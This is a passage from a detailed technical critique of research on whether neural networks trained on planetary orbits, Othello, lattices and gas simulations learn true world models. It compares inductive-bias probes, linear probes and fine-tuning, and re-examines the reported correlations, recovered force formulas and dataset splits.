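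The bad predictions may simply result from the wide range of forces in the data. Planet masses vary by a factor of 10,000, star masses by a factor of ten and orbit sizes by a factor of 140, so force varies by a factor of about two billion. Unless Vafa and colleagues trained on logarithms, which they do not mention, the squared error depends almost entirely on the few heavy planets close to their stars. A model could greatly reduce this error and still be wrong about most planets by a large factor. The nearest-neighbour oracle avoids this problem because it does not learn by minimising a total error.

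The two force experiments are easy to confuse. Internò and colleagues show how narrow the fine-tuning data are with a plot in which every star has a mass of 1, which fits the solar-system experiment. But they compare their own formula with the one for galaxy 1, which comes from the force-magnitude experiment, where star masses vary from 0.5 to 5.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Vafa notes that language models learn Newton's laws explicitly in training. A model can therefore know a law and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers, so failure in the orbit experiments is weaker evidence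 that a model doesn't know the law.

### Lattices and Othello

The lattice and the board game Othello allow a cleaner test, because their states are discrete and the researcher does not have to choose units. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next token: transformers, two older recurrent networks (a basic RNN and an LSTM), and two recent state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). The recurrent and state-space models read a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory. The top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time in Othello, and always in the lattice. Vafa and colleagues then ran the probe on these models and on untrained copies with random weights.

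| Untrained → pretrained | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
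| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

The lattice scores in the table are for a line of five positions. Pretraining raised R-IB for every network and D-IB for all but the transformer, so the networks had learned something about position. Scores were high on shorter lines and fell as the number of positions grew.

The Othello results are less straightforward. Pretraining lowered D-IB for every network and did not improve the transformer's R-IB. Taken literally, these scores mean that the transformer's inductive bias was closer to the true board before pretraining than after it.

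The test inputs may partly explain this. Two sequences that lead to the same board must fill the same squares, so a network that registers only which squares are full, not the order of play, respects state perfectly. Vafa and colleagues tried to prevent this shortcut by using 210 openings that reorder the same ten moves. But they also tested on the shorter sequences that begin each opening, and these fill different squares, so an untrained transformer may be using the shortcut there.

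Vafa and colleagues also suggest that the pretrained networks learned which moves are legal rather than the true state. Two different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves, and training a network only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues therefore split D-IB by whether the two boards in a pair have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. The other four networks showed the same pattern, in Othello and in the lattice. When they fine-tuned a Mamba model to reconstruct the board, the model often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This is the most convincing result in the paper because it identifies a specific alternative to the true state, and the pretraining task explains why a network would learn it.

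The scores also depend on the fine-tuning settings, which Vafa and colleagues varied for Othello. With 100 examples, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 500 hardly changed the transformer's scores, but the RNN's R-IB fell from 0.670 to 0.550 and its D-IB rose from 0.756 to 0.868. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 had a larger effect, lowering the transformer's R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raising its D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853. No single pair of scores therefore describes a model's inductive bias, and models can be meaningfully compared only at the same settings.

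### Do the scores predict performance on new tasks?

Vafa and colleagues argue that the scores have practical value because models with a better inductive bias do better on new tasks. They fine-tuned the ten Othello networks, pretrained and untrained, to judge from the moves which colour has more tiles, whether black has more tiles in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more tiles along the edge. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which rises when either score improves, and report only the absolute value of its correlation with each measure of performance. For accuracy, the correlations on the three tasks are 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960.

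The published scores show that the reported correlations have the wrong sign. Recalculating them from the scores reproduces their magnitudes to within 0.005, but a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy on all three tasks. The paper's caption gives a different ratio, R-IB / D-IB, which does not reproduce the figures. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN. Its D-IB is 0.990, which makes its ratio about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5, and its accuracy is the lowest or nearly the lowest on every task. Without it, the correlation for the edge task is still negative, at −0.43.

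R-IB alone correlates with accuracy in the expected direction, at 0.53 for the overall majority and 0.77 for the edge. Respecting state may therefore help with new tasks, but the combined measure does not support the claim.

The transformer is a counterexample. Pretraining left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB but raised its accuracy on the overall majority from 75.4% to 95.6%, so it had learned something useful about the board that neither score reflected.

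### The case against ordinary probes

Vafa and colleagues prefer their test to an ordinary probe mainly because a probe may decode several descriptions of the state without showing which one the model relies on.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the continuous coordinates of orbits and varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the geometry of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes, with an R² of about 0.998, and force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Someone who probed the 100-position model only for force might conclude from the R² of about 0.9 that the model was Newtonian. Liu and colleagues conclude that this model fits ellipses, as Kepler did. Their conclusion also rests on probes, and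 only an intervention on the activations could establish which quantities the model uses.

Vafa and colleagues also object that a probe's score depends on how the researcher describes the state. R-IB and D-IB avoid this problem because they depend only on whether two states are equal. The orbit version still has it because it uses linear functions of the state and distances between states, both of which change if the researcher replaces masses with their logarithms or positions with angles and distances. A model that represented each orbit by its ellipse and the planet's place on it would have equivalent information about the motion, but could still score badly because the Newtonian variables are nonlinear functions of the variables it uses.

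### Prior knowledge or the fine-tuning procedure

A poor score could also come from the fine-tuning procedure. Gradient descent may fail to use what a model has learned, for example because a randomly initialised head distorts the features.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the fine-tuning task. Park trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them, without showing it their coordinates. Its activations nevertheless formed a recognisable world map. Park then fine-tuned copies on data that included 100 invented cities. The copy fine-tuned on angles could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but the copy fine-tuned on distances could use them only for distances, although both started from the same trained model. Park suggests that such failures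 may occur because the original representation was fragmented or because gradient descent did not make the right changes to it.

The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects the result. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, pretrained small transformers to compute properties of permutations (orderings of a list), then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new property. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a pretrained model's accuracy was 11.7 percentage points higher than an untrained one's. With a rate of 0.0003, the advantage was only 3.0 points. A measure of prior knowledge based on this advantage would therefore be about four times as large at the lower rate.

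Vafa and colleagues only partly guard against this. They searched for a good learning rate in the force-vector experiment, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain that result. In the Othello tests, they varied the number of steps and examples but not the learning rate, and they report no untrained baseline for orbits. Their oracles show that a learner given the true state can do the tasks, but not that fine-tuning would succeed on a transformer that encoded the state.

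Pretraining choices may also have contributed. The orbit model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and each bin starts with a random vector, so the model has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that in the released model, a linear map from these vectors recovers the coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. They call this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, since force depends on distance. That is too strong, because later layers can correct for poor input vectors, and the model's forecasts could hardly be so accurate unless it represented the planets' positions precisely. But poor input vectors could well make it harder to learn a new function of position from 100 examples.

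Vafa and colleagues could reply that the fine-tuning procedure is part of what they mean to measure. They define a foundation model as a learning method, and its failures, whatever their cause, affect anyone who fine-tunes it for a new task. This reasonably defends the probe as a measure of how useful a model is as a starting point. It doesn't show that pretraining taught the orbit model only piecemeal heuristics, because that claim is about the weights before fine-tuning.

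Comparing several models under one procedure avoids part of the problem. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) does this with transformers trained on planetary orbits, each about the same size as Vafa and colleagues' model. The models differ in their pretraining, for example in whether they also learned to predict angular momentum. The paper gives each model a new linear head, then fine-tunes all of its weights for 1,000 updates on 25 force labels per orbit. Because the fine-tuning is the same, any difference in how well two models learn force must come from pretraining or chance. A difference that comes from pretraining could still reflect how easily a model adapts as well as what it has learned.

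## The planetary orbit experiments compared

Internò and colleagues' main evidence that fine-tuning hides what a model has learned comes from planetary orbits, the one system on which both teams looked for a physical law. They used a transformer of the same size as in the original orbit study, tried six ways of predicting the gravitational force, and scored each on 50 out-of-distribution test sets:

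| Method | Correlation with true force | MAPE (%) | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the tenth block (PhyIP) | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 24.5 ± 4.2 | 0.83 |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 65.2 ± 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Time-dependent linear probe | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 12.1 ± 1.2 | 0.92 |
| MLP probe | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 22.5 ± 3.0 | 0.77 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 45.3 ± 5.1 | 0.42 |
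| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 ± 0.35 | 81.5 ± 12.4 | 0.00 |

Internò and colleagues label the last row "IBP", for inductive bias probe, but the result comes from plain fine-tuning on forces, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the calibration curve of Vafa and colleagues.

The fine-tuned model's correlation also varied widely around its average of 0.05. If the margins are standard deviations across test sets, the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.3 on roughly a third of the sets. The model's percentage error is slightly below the 100% that always predicting zero would give.

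### What a correlation of 0.91 rules out

The best evidence for PhyIP is the contrast between the first two rows, which both use a linear probe and differ only in its input. Probing the tenth block instead of the raw input doubles the correlation and cuts the percentage error by more than half, so the network's nonlinear layers have made the force much easier to extract with a linear probe.

It is less clear that the network *learned* to do this, because Internò and colleagues did not probe an untrained network. Two of them later coauthored *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), which calls the usual test "too permissive" because a linear probe can also read variables from a large enough set of random features. In the paper's simulation, two hidden variables pass through a fixed random transformation and then a small network. When that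 network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe on the untrained version recovered both variables almost perfectly. Out-of-distribution tests distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, but the difference nearly disappeared when the networks were very wide.

The orbit model has 768 activations per block, but gravitational force is a much steeper function of the input than the variables in that simulation. The linear probe also did worse on the orbit model's early blocks than on its later ones, which have the same number of activations. Width alone is therefore not enough to make the force readable, though width and depth together might be.

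A correlation of 0.91 also does not single out the correct force law, because incorrect rules can correlate with the true force almost as strongly. Suppose all planets have the same mass, distances are spread evenly between 0.3 and 42 astronomical units (AU), and star masses are spread evenly between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's. A rule that got the distance right but ignored the star's mass would have a correlation of 0.90 with the true force. If the star's mass is fixed instead, a force that falls as 1/r also has a correlation of 0.90 with one that falls as 1/r². Both forces have a few very large values close to the star, and these dominate the correlation.

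The percentage error distinguishes better between the rules. Even with the best constant factor, the rule that ignores the star's mass would have a MAPE of 52%, and the 1/r rule 41%. PhyIP's 24.5% is well below both. The test systems lie outside the training ranges, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the probe captured more than the fact that force generally weakens with distance.

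### The solar system

Internò and colleagues also tested both methods on the eight planets of our solar system. The linear probe usually did better, but it failed on Venus and Uranus. For Venus, the correlation between its predictions and the true force fell to about 0.4, and its error rose above 50%. For Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8 and the error was about 70%, so the predictions rose and fell with the true force but had the wrong size.

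Internò and colleagues suggest that the size of the predicted force drifts away from the training distribution at the outer boundary of the solar system. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they do not list Neptune as a failure, although it is about 1.5 times as far from the Sun as Uranus. The training data also include orbits of up to 42 AU, more than twice the size of Uranus's, and Vafa and colleagues chose their ranges so that the solar system would fall inside them. Both failures occurred on systems of a kind that the model had trained on, although Internò and colleagues present this as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation.

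The fine-tuned model had a correlation of about zero on the inner planets and about −0.9 on Jupiter. Internò and colleagues interpret the Jupiter result as a force that pushes the planet away from its star, and conclude that fine-tuning destroyed a correct model of the physics. They add that the linear probe's correlation was above 0.85 "on these same planets", which cannot be true of Venus.

A correlation of −0.9 is poor evidence that fine-tuning destroyed the relevant information. Multiplying the predictions by a negative number would turn it into 0.9, so the fine-tuned model's output still followed the force on Jupiter closely. Feature distortion or a badly chosen learning rate can cause an error like this without the model losing that information.

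These single-planet correlations also provide little evidence about the inverse-square law. Most of the planets have nearly circular orbits, so their distance from the Sun hardly changes. On a circular orbit, the two components of the force are the planet's coordinates relative to the Sun multiplied by a negative constant, so any model that can output those coordinates can achieve a perfect correlation. If the correlations are for the *magnitude* of the force, they depend on very small variations. The force on Venus varies by less than 3% over its orbit, so slight errors could ruin the correlation but could not produce an error above 50%.

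### Unequal training data

The linear probe and the fine-tuned model learned from different examples, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the method. Internò and colleagues fitted the probe on 10,000 sequences from varied solar systems. If they used the force at every position, the probe had millions of labels. Their fine-tuning data had a single star mass and match the data from the original force-vector experiment, which had only eight orbits and at most 80 labels.

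Such narrow data may well explain why the fine-tuned model failed to predict force vectors in unfamiliar systems. Internò and colleagues also blame the lack of variety, but they treat it as a flaw of fine-tuning. A linear probe trained on the same eight orbits might have failed too, since it would have needed to estimate 769 weights for each force component from 80 examples.

The single star mass probably accounts for only a small part of the drop in correlation to 0.05. As calculated above, a model that got everything right except the star's mass could still have a correlation of about 0.9, so the drop must come mainly from something else, such as the small number of labels or orbits.

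Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned their transformers on the orbits of eight named planets, using a separate copy for each orbit and sampling interval, and then changed the star's mass without further training. Some changes to pretraining made the predicted *direction* of the force carry over better to the new mass, so the narrow fine-tuning data don't determine the result by themselves.

The learning rates also differ. Internò and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as exactly following the original study, but their rate of 0.001 is five times the 0.0002 that worked best for force vectors in that study, and higher than the 0.0006 that Vafa and colleagues used for pretraining. A rate this high could do much more damage to the model's features.

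The two methods may also have been predicting different quantities. The forces in Internò and colleagues' fine-tuning data cluster around 1, as they would if scaled within each sequence like the original force vectors. The forces in their pretraining data have long tails in both directions, which suggests that those are unscaled. If the forces in the 50 test sets are also unscaled, the fine-tuned model was trained on scaled forces but scored on unscaled ones. For circular orbits with sizes between 0.3 and 42 AU, perfect predictions of the scaled force vectors would have a correlation of only about 0.15 with the unscaled vectors, which is well within the margin of the reported 0.05.

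None of this explains the strange laws of gravity in the original study. Those came from the force-magnitude experiment. Its fine-tuning data covered about 9,000 varied systems, almost as many as Internò and colleagues used for their linear probe, so a lack of variety in star mass cannot be the cause.

Internò and colleagues do not report repeating that experiment. To show that fine-tuning was at fault, they would have needed to both fit their linear probe and fine-tune the model on the same 9,000 systems. The enormous range of the forces remains a plausible reason for the strange formulas, and it would affect any method that minimises squared error, including ridge regression.

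### Choosing the layer on the test data

Internò and colleagues chose the tenth block by its score on the 50 test sets, so luck probably inflated that score slightly. If the margin of 0.02 is a standard deviation across 50 independent test sets, the average score has a standard error of about 0.003, and picking the best of 12 equally good blocks would raise the expected score by about 0.005. Even if 0.02 is the standard error, the increase would be only about 0.03.

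However, the test sets may not be independent, because the paper's appendix lists the orbit test data as five "galaxies" instead of 50 sets. If the 50 sets come from five groups of similar systems, chance could affect the results more, but it could hardly explain the difference between 0.91 and 0.05.

A larger concern is that this choice benefited only some of the methods. PhyIP uses whichever block works best on the test systems, while both kinds of fine-tuning take their output from the end of the network.

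Choosing the tenth block may also limit how far the result generalises, because a different block might be best for changes in mass and velocity other than those in these 50 sets. The score of 0.91 is what a linear probe can achieve on these systems, and a researcher who had to choose a block before seeing any unfamiliar systems might not match it.

### The recovered formulas

Internò and colleagues say that their probe recovered Newton's inverse-square law. Of the seven formulas that symbolic regression returned, they print three:

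| Their description | Formula for the force | Value at r = 1 | Value at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 1/(1/r + 1.16) | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Medium complexity | sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)) | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Best | 0.1/r² + sin(…) | 0.1 plus the sine term | 0.001 plus the sine term |

The simplest formula, r/(1 + 1.16r), rises with distance everywhere and levels off near 0.86. It gives a force 71% larger at r = 10 than at r = 1, whereas Newton's law gives a force one hundredth as large. The second formula doesn't describe gravity either, because it rises up to a distance of about 22 AU before falling.

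The simplest formula that Internò and colleagues report also closely resembles the one they present as a failure. For fine-tuning, they quote a formula from the original study that includes the factor 1/(1/r + m₂), where m₂ is the star's mass, and they label this factor "distorted decay". Their own simplest formula is the same expression with 1.16 in place of m₂.

The claim of recovery therefore rests on the third formula, which does contain 1/r². The paper calls the formula's other term "residual noise" and says that it vanishes, but prints it only as "sin(…)", without the argument. Because a sine can take any value between −1 and 1, it can be ten times as large as the inverse-square term at 1 AU and 1,000 times as large at 10 AU. Unless the argument keeps the sine very close to zero over almost the whole range of distances, the formula is mostly a sine with a small inverse-square correction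 near the star.

The formula also depends on the masses incorrectly. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product m₁m₂. In the main text, Internò and colleagues write their formula as 1/r² plus a function of r and the star's mass, m₂, so m₂ can appear only in the part they call noise. Doubling the star's mass would leave the 1/r² term unchanged. The planet's mass is missing entirely, which is less surprising because the model can barely infer it from the positions.

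A possible explanation is that the probe's targets were scaled after all. The first two formulas give forces of around 0.5 to 0.8 at most distances, whereas 1/r² averages only 0.08 between 0.3 and 42 AU. If the forces in each sequence were scaled so that the largest was 1, the scaled force would be (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the star in that sequence. Both masses cancel, and r_min² differs between orbits, so symbolic regression could not have found a formula in r, m₁ and m₂ alone that was correct for every system. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem in their force-magnitude experiment by leaving the forces unscaled to preserve the effect of the star's mass.

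Internò and colleagues also tested the third formula by itself and found much smaller errors on the 50 test sets than with the formula from the original study. This comparison is hard to interpret because the original study gives its formulas only up to a constant factor, so they have to be rescaled before their errors mean anything. The original study's formula is also one of five from the same fine-tuned model, and the other four are completely different.

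These formulas add almost nothing to the correlation of 0.91, and they make PhyIP look worse than its other scores do. A percentage error of 24.5% on varied systems is incompatible with a force that grows with distance, unless the forces are scaled. The search may have summarised a reasonably good probe poorly. Internò and colleagues could have checked this by running the same search on the true forces, as the original study did with its oracle.

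### Kepler's laws or Newton's

Liu and colleagues explain the failure in the original study differently. They accept that the transformer did not learn Newton's law and ask what about its training kept it from learning the law. They describe the original result as a failure of the model's internal representations to encode gravity, although Vafa and colleagues tested how the model adapts and did not probe its activations for force.

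They first suspect the division of each coordinate into bins, because the bins' embeddings (the vectors that represent them) predict the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86 in the released model. If the bins cover −50 to 50 AU evenly, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The embeddings capture the overall order of the bins but scramble nearby positions.

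The fit weights every bin equally, including bins near the edges that planets rarely visit, so the embeddings may be better for the bins that planets visit often. The result is also compatible with Internò and colleagues' score of 0.91, which comes from the tenth block, by which point earlier layers could have corrected for poor embeddings.

Liu and colleagues then studied how such maps form, using small transformers trained on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the map's error followed

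1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33.

The map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. For 7,000 bins and the original study's 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a nearly perfect map, with 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value for the released model is 0.14. The formula clearly does not extend to that scale, and the improvement also slowed markedly with large amounts of data. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped much more than enlarging the embeddings.

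The other remedy is to use continuous coordinates, which had worked less well than bins in the original study. Liu and colleagues attribute that to small errors that grow as the model forecasts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model less sensitive to such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every data size tested.

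How well even these improved models encoded force depended on the context length, the number of past positions the model can use. With two positions, linear probes recovered force better than the ellipse (R² of about 0.999 against 0.9). With 100, they recovered the ellipse better (0.998 against 0.9). The probes for the ellipse covered the lengths of its axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and whose length depends on how elongated the orbit is.

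Liu and colleagues call the two-position model Newtonian, because it computes a force from the current motion, and the 100-position model Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. The scores changed steadily with context length between 2 and 100 positions.

Force scores better than the ellipse when the context is short and worse when it is long. This reversal is more convincing than any of the four scores alone, because it can't be explained by force being harder to read. Force could be harder than an ellipse for a linear probe to read in any model, since it varies by a factor of 81 on the most elongated orbits in the data while the shape of the ellipse stays constant. But that would lower the force score at both context lengths.

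However, the result for two positions is close to inevitable. Two positions show where the planet would go if it moved in a straight line at constant speed. To predict the next position, the model has to calculate how far gravity bends the path away from that line, and over a short interval this bend is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, the model can infer the orbit from its shape. This should also improve its predictions, because Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave more accurate forecasts, and their most Newtonian model predicted less accurately than their most Keplerian one.

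A long history was even more useful to the original orbit model. At 1 AU from a star of the Sun's mass, gravity bends a planet's path by about 0.0145 AU between one weekly position and the next, and each bin is about 0.0143 AU wide. At 10 AU, the bend is only 1% of a bin. Two or three weekly positions therefore reveal almost nothing about the force on most planets, so the model has to combine many. With six months between positions, the bend is much larger, though at 30 AU it is still less than one bin. Shortening the context produced a Newtonian model when the coordinates were continuous, but it would probably ruin this model's predictions.

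This makes it plausible that the original model is Keplerian, but no one has shown it. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a short essay about the work, Liu says that the transformer in the original study was learning Kepler's laws, but acknowledges leaving out the details about bins. The probes for ellipses were all run on new, smaller models with continuous coordinates, a single time interval and identical stars. The only probe that Liu and colleagues report on the released model is of its embeddings. Internò and colleagues probed their model for force, not the ellipse.

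Liu also argues that a model can represent the world well without being Newtonian. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations. If the only task is to predict planetary orbits, several internal models may work equally well, and only more varied tasks would favour Newton's. For example, Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion, but an ellipse is useless for predicting it. On this view, the original model did learn the physics in its data, but its training did not favour one correct description over another.

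The conference version of the paper is less cautious. In its abstract, Liu and colleagues say that the underlying law is "impossible to learn" without simple built-in assumptions such as smoothness and locality. Their experiments show that these assumptions help in one simplified setting, which does not prove that a model cannot learn the law without them.

### Similar scores, opposite conclusions

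Internò and colleagues see their results as complementary to this work. They acknowledge that models with the right built-in assumptions encode force more precisely, but argue that the physical laws are "already emerging" in their own model without those assumptions. Liu and colleagues would probably draw the opposite conclusion from the same score.

The two papers use different measures, which makes the disagreement easy to miss. Internò and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, while Liu and colleagues report an R² of about 0.9. R² cannot exceed the square of the correlation, and equals it only when the predictions have the best possible scale and offset. A correlation of 0.91 therefore means an R² of at most 0.83, with at least 17% of the variance unexplained. PhyIP's R² could be much lower, since its predictions for Uranus show that its scale can be badly wrong.

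The model that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian has a higher R² for force than the model from which Internò and colleagues say they recovered Newton's law "with high fidelity". An R² of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95.

The scores are not strictly comparable, because Internò and colleagues gave their probe a harder test. They used systems outside the training range, with many different star masses. In the Keplerian model's data, every star is the same, so force depends only on the planet's position. Both teams report the score from their best layer.

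Liu and colleagues can call a score of 0.9 for force low because force reaches 0.999 in another model and the ellipse reaches 0.998 in the same one. Internò and colleagues, however, compare only different ways of extracting force, so they cannot show whether the frozen model encodes some other description of the orbit better. If a linear probe on the tenth block recovered the shape of the ellipse with a correlation of 0.99, the 0.91 for force would look like a by-product of a Keplerian model, but if it recovered the ellipse poorly, the case for a Newtonian one would be much stronger.

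## The fluid and stellar simulations compared

In the orbit experiments, the linear probe learned from thousands of varied systems, while the fine-tuned model learned from only a few from a narrow range. Internò and colleagues also compared the methods on three gas simulations, where both apparently learned from the same labelled data. Fine-tuning did not collapse there as it had on orbits. It did about as well as the linear probe on two of the simulations and far better on the third, though Internò and colleagues count even this success against fine-tuning.

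### Three simulations and one energy law

The data come from *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of physics simulations. In the turbulent radiative layer simulation, cold dense gas and hot thin gas slide past each other in two dimensions, and the gas that mixes between them radiates its heat away. The red supergiant simulation models convection in the star's outer layers, and the supernova simulation models a blast wave moving through a cold, dense cloud.

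Internò and colleagues trained four networks on each system to predict the next snapshot. Two were the original 2015 U-Net and UNetConvNext, a U-Net with newer building blocks. The others were a Fourier neural operator (FNO) and a TFNO, which stores the FNO's weights in compressed form. The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the total internal energy of the gas at the next snapshot.

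Internal energy is the energy of the random motion of a gas's particles, and it excludes the kinetic energy of the flow as a whole. According to Ohana and colleagues, its density is 1.5 times the pressure P in all three systems, not just in the turbulent layer. The total is therefore

E = 1.5 Σ P ΔV,

where ΔV is again the volume of a grid cell. Pressure is one of the inputs in every case, so the current energy is a linear function of what the network receives.

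For the supergiant, the probe's target is density times the energy per unit mass, u, which is just 1.5 times the pressure. Internò and colleagues make the task sound harder than it is by saying that the probe must work out u from pressure and density. Internal energy isn't conserved in any of the three simulations, since the gas exchanges energy with radiation, but they also describe the experiments as a test of whether the models learned that it is.

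Internò and colleagues make more serious errors in describing the supernova. They describe a collapsing star with nuclear burning and speeds near that of light, and say that the target energy comes from a lookup table for nuclear matter. According to the dataset's documentation, Polymathic AI's *Supernova Explosion in a Turbulent Interstellar Medium in Galaxies*, the simulation contains an ideal gas, and the explosion is a large amount of heat added at the centre of the cloud. Internò and colleagues also swap the equations that Ohana and colleagues give for the supernova and the supergiant. These may only be errors in the write-up. If they did use a nuclear lookup table, the target was not the energy of the simulated gas, and a probe's failure to predict it would not be evidence about the model.

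### Were the test systems new?

Internò and colleagues call all 39 test simulations out-of-distribution, but The Well's own documentation contradicts this:

| | Turbulent layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations for training the network | 72 | 23 | 592 |
| Simulations for fitting the probe | 9 | 3 | 74 |
| Simulations for testing | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Internò and colleagues' description of the test | Nine unseen cooling rates | Three phases of the star's evolution | 27 environments with different gas densities and metallicities |
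| Contents of the dataset | Nine cooling rates, with ten simulations of each | 29 extracts from one long simulation | One starting temperature, density and metallicity |

The turbulent layer is the clearest case because Polymathic AI's *Turbulent Radiative Layer* lists only nine cooling rates. If all nine were in the test and unseen in training, there would be none left to train on. The numbers 72, 9 and 9 match The Well's standard split, which divides the ten simulations at each cooling rate into eight for training, one for validation and one for testing. Under that split, the test simulations differ from the training simulations only in the small random disturbances at the start.

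At best, the three supergiant tests use different stretches of a single simulation of one star. The supernova dataset does not contain 27 environments, though another dataset in The Well, on turbulent clouds without explosions, has 27 combinations of temperature, density and metallicity (the share of heavier elements, which affects how fast gas cools).

The prediction errors of Internò and colleagues also suggest an ordinary test, because they are close to those that Ohana and colleagues report for the same designs on the standard test set. On the turbulent layer, the four networks have errors of 0.20, 0.26, 0.49 and 0.58, against 0.20, 0.24, 0.50 and 0.50 in Ohana and colleagues. The supernova errors are 0.30 to 0.40, against 0.31 to 0.38. Ohana and colleagues divide the typical error by the standard deviation of the true field, so a network that always predicted the field's average would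 score 1. Internò and colleagues probably use the same measure. Unless Internò and colleagues ran new simulations that they don't mention, their experiments test generalisation to new starting conditions and not to new physical parameters.

### Scores by method

The table gives each method's percentage error (MAPE) for the total energy. The linear probe figures for the first two systems come from UNetConvNext, the network with the lowest prediction error.

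| Method | Turbulent layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (PhyIP) | 36.9 ± 1.2 | 18.2 ± 0.9 | 140.4 |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 58.5 ± 4.1 | 88.2 ± 3.5 | 142.1 ± 15.0 |
| Time-dependent linear probe | 22.1 ± 1.0 | 15.4 ± 0.8 | 93.2 ± 11.5 |
| MLP probe | 37.2 ± 1.5 | 19.1 ± 1.2 | 125.5 ± 14.2 |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 32.5 ± 2.8 | 23.4 ± 4.1 | 65.0 ± 13.1 |
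| Full fine-tuning | 41.2 ± 3.5 | 21.1 ± 6.4 | 18.3 ± 18.5 |

The linear probe, the MLP probe and both kinds of fine-tuning are within nine percentage points of one another on the turbulent layer and the supergiant. Internò and colleagues say that both kinds of fine-tuning do slightly worse than the linear probe on the turbulent layer. This is narrowly true by correlation (0.80 and 0.81 against 0.83), but last-layer fine-tuning has a lower percentage error than the linear probe. On the supergiant, full fine-tuning is three points worse, but the margin of error is six points and there are only three test simulations.

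They nevertheless cite these two systems as cases where fine-tuning distorted a valid linear structure. The scores give very little support for that, and fit better with the view that the collapse on orbits had a lot to do with the narrow fine-tuning data. The learning rate was 0.001 in both sets of experiments, so a high rate does not always ruin a model.

On the supergiant, the time-dependent probe has the lowest error of all and a correlation of 0.95, which is odd because it has only three labelled simulations from which to fit each step's matrix and offset. Three examples can't determine the weights for hundreds of activations. Much of the probe's success probably comes from the offsets, which can store an average energy. Internò and colleagues don't report the obvious check, a baseline that ignores the activations and always gives the average energy in the fitting data. Such a baseline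 could do well on the supergiant, because all of the simulations show the same star and Ohana and colleagues say that the star eventually settles into a steady state.

### The raw-input baseline

Internò and colleagues rely on the raw-input baseline to show that the networks learned something. On the supergiant, the baseline's error is nearly five times that of the linear probe on activations, which they say proves "high-level abstraction". But the two probes also differ in ways other than their input.

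The probe on activations is a 1×1 convolution, which uses the same weights in every cell. The raw-input probe instead gives every number in the flattened fields its own weight, or 65,536 weights for the turbulent layer, while the nine fitting simulations supply only about 900 pairs of consecutive snapshots. The imbalance is much worse for the supergiant, where the probe would have 1.3 million weights and about 300 examples at the 64 × 64 × 64 input resolution that Internò and colleagues give.

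The baseline would predict the current energy exactly with a weight of 1.5ΔV on every pressure value and zero on everything else. But many other sets of weights fit 900 examples equally well, and ridge regression selects the one with the smallest weights, which may be far from uniform. The baseline therefore fails because it has to learn from very little data that every cell counts equally, a fact that is built into the probe on activations.

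Suppose the raw-input probe were also a 1×1 convolution. This is a calculation from the definitions, since Internò and colleagues report no such test. For the turbulent layer, the probe would have four weights, for density, pressure and two velocities, and one offset:

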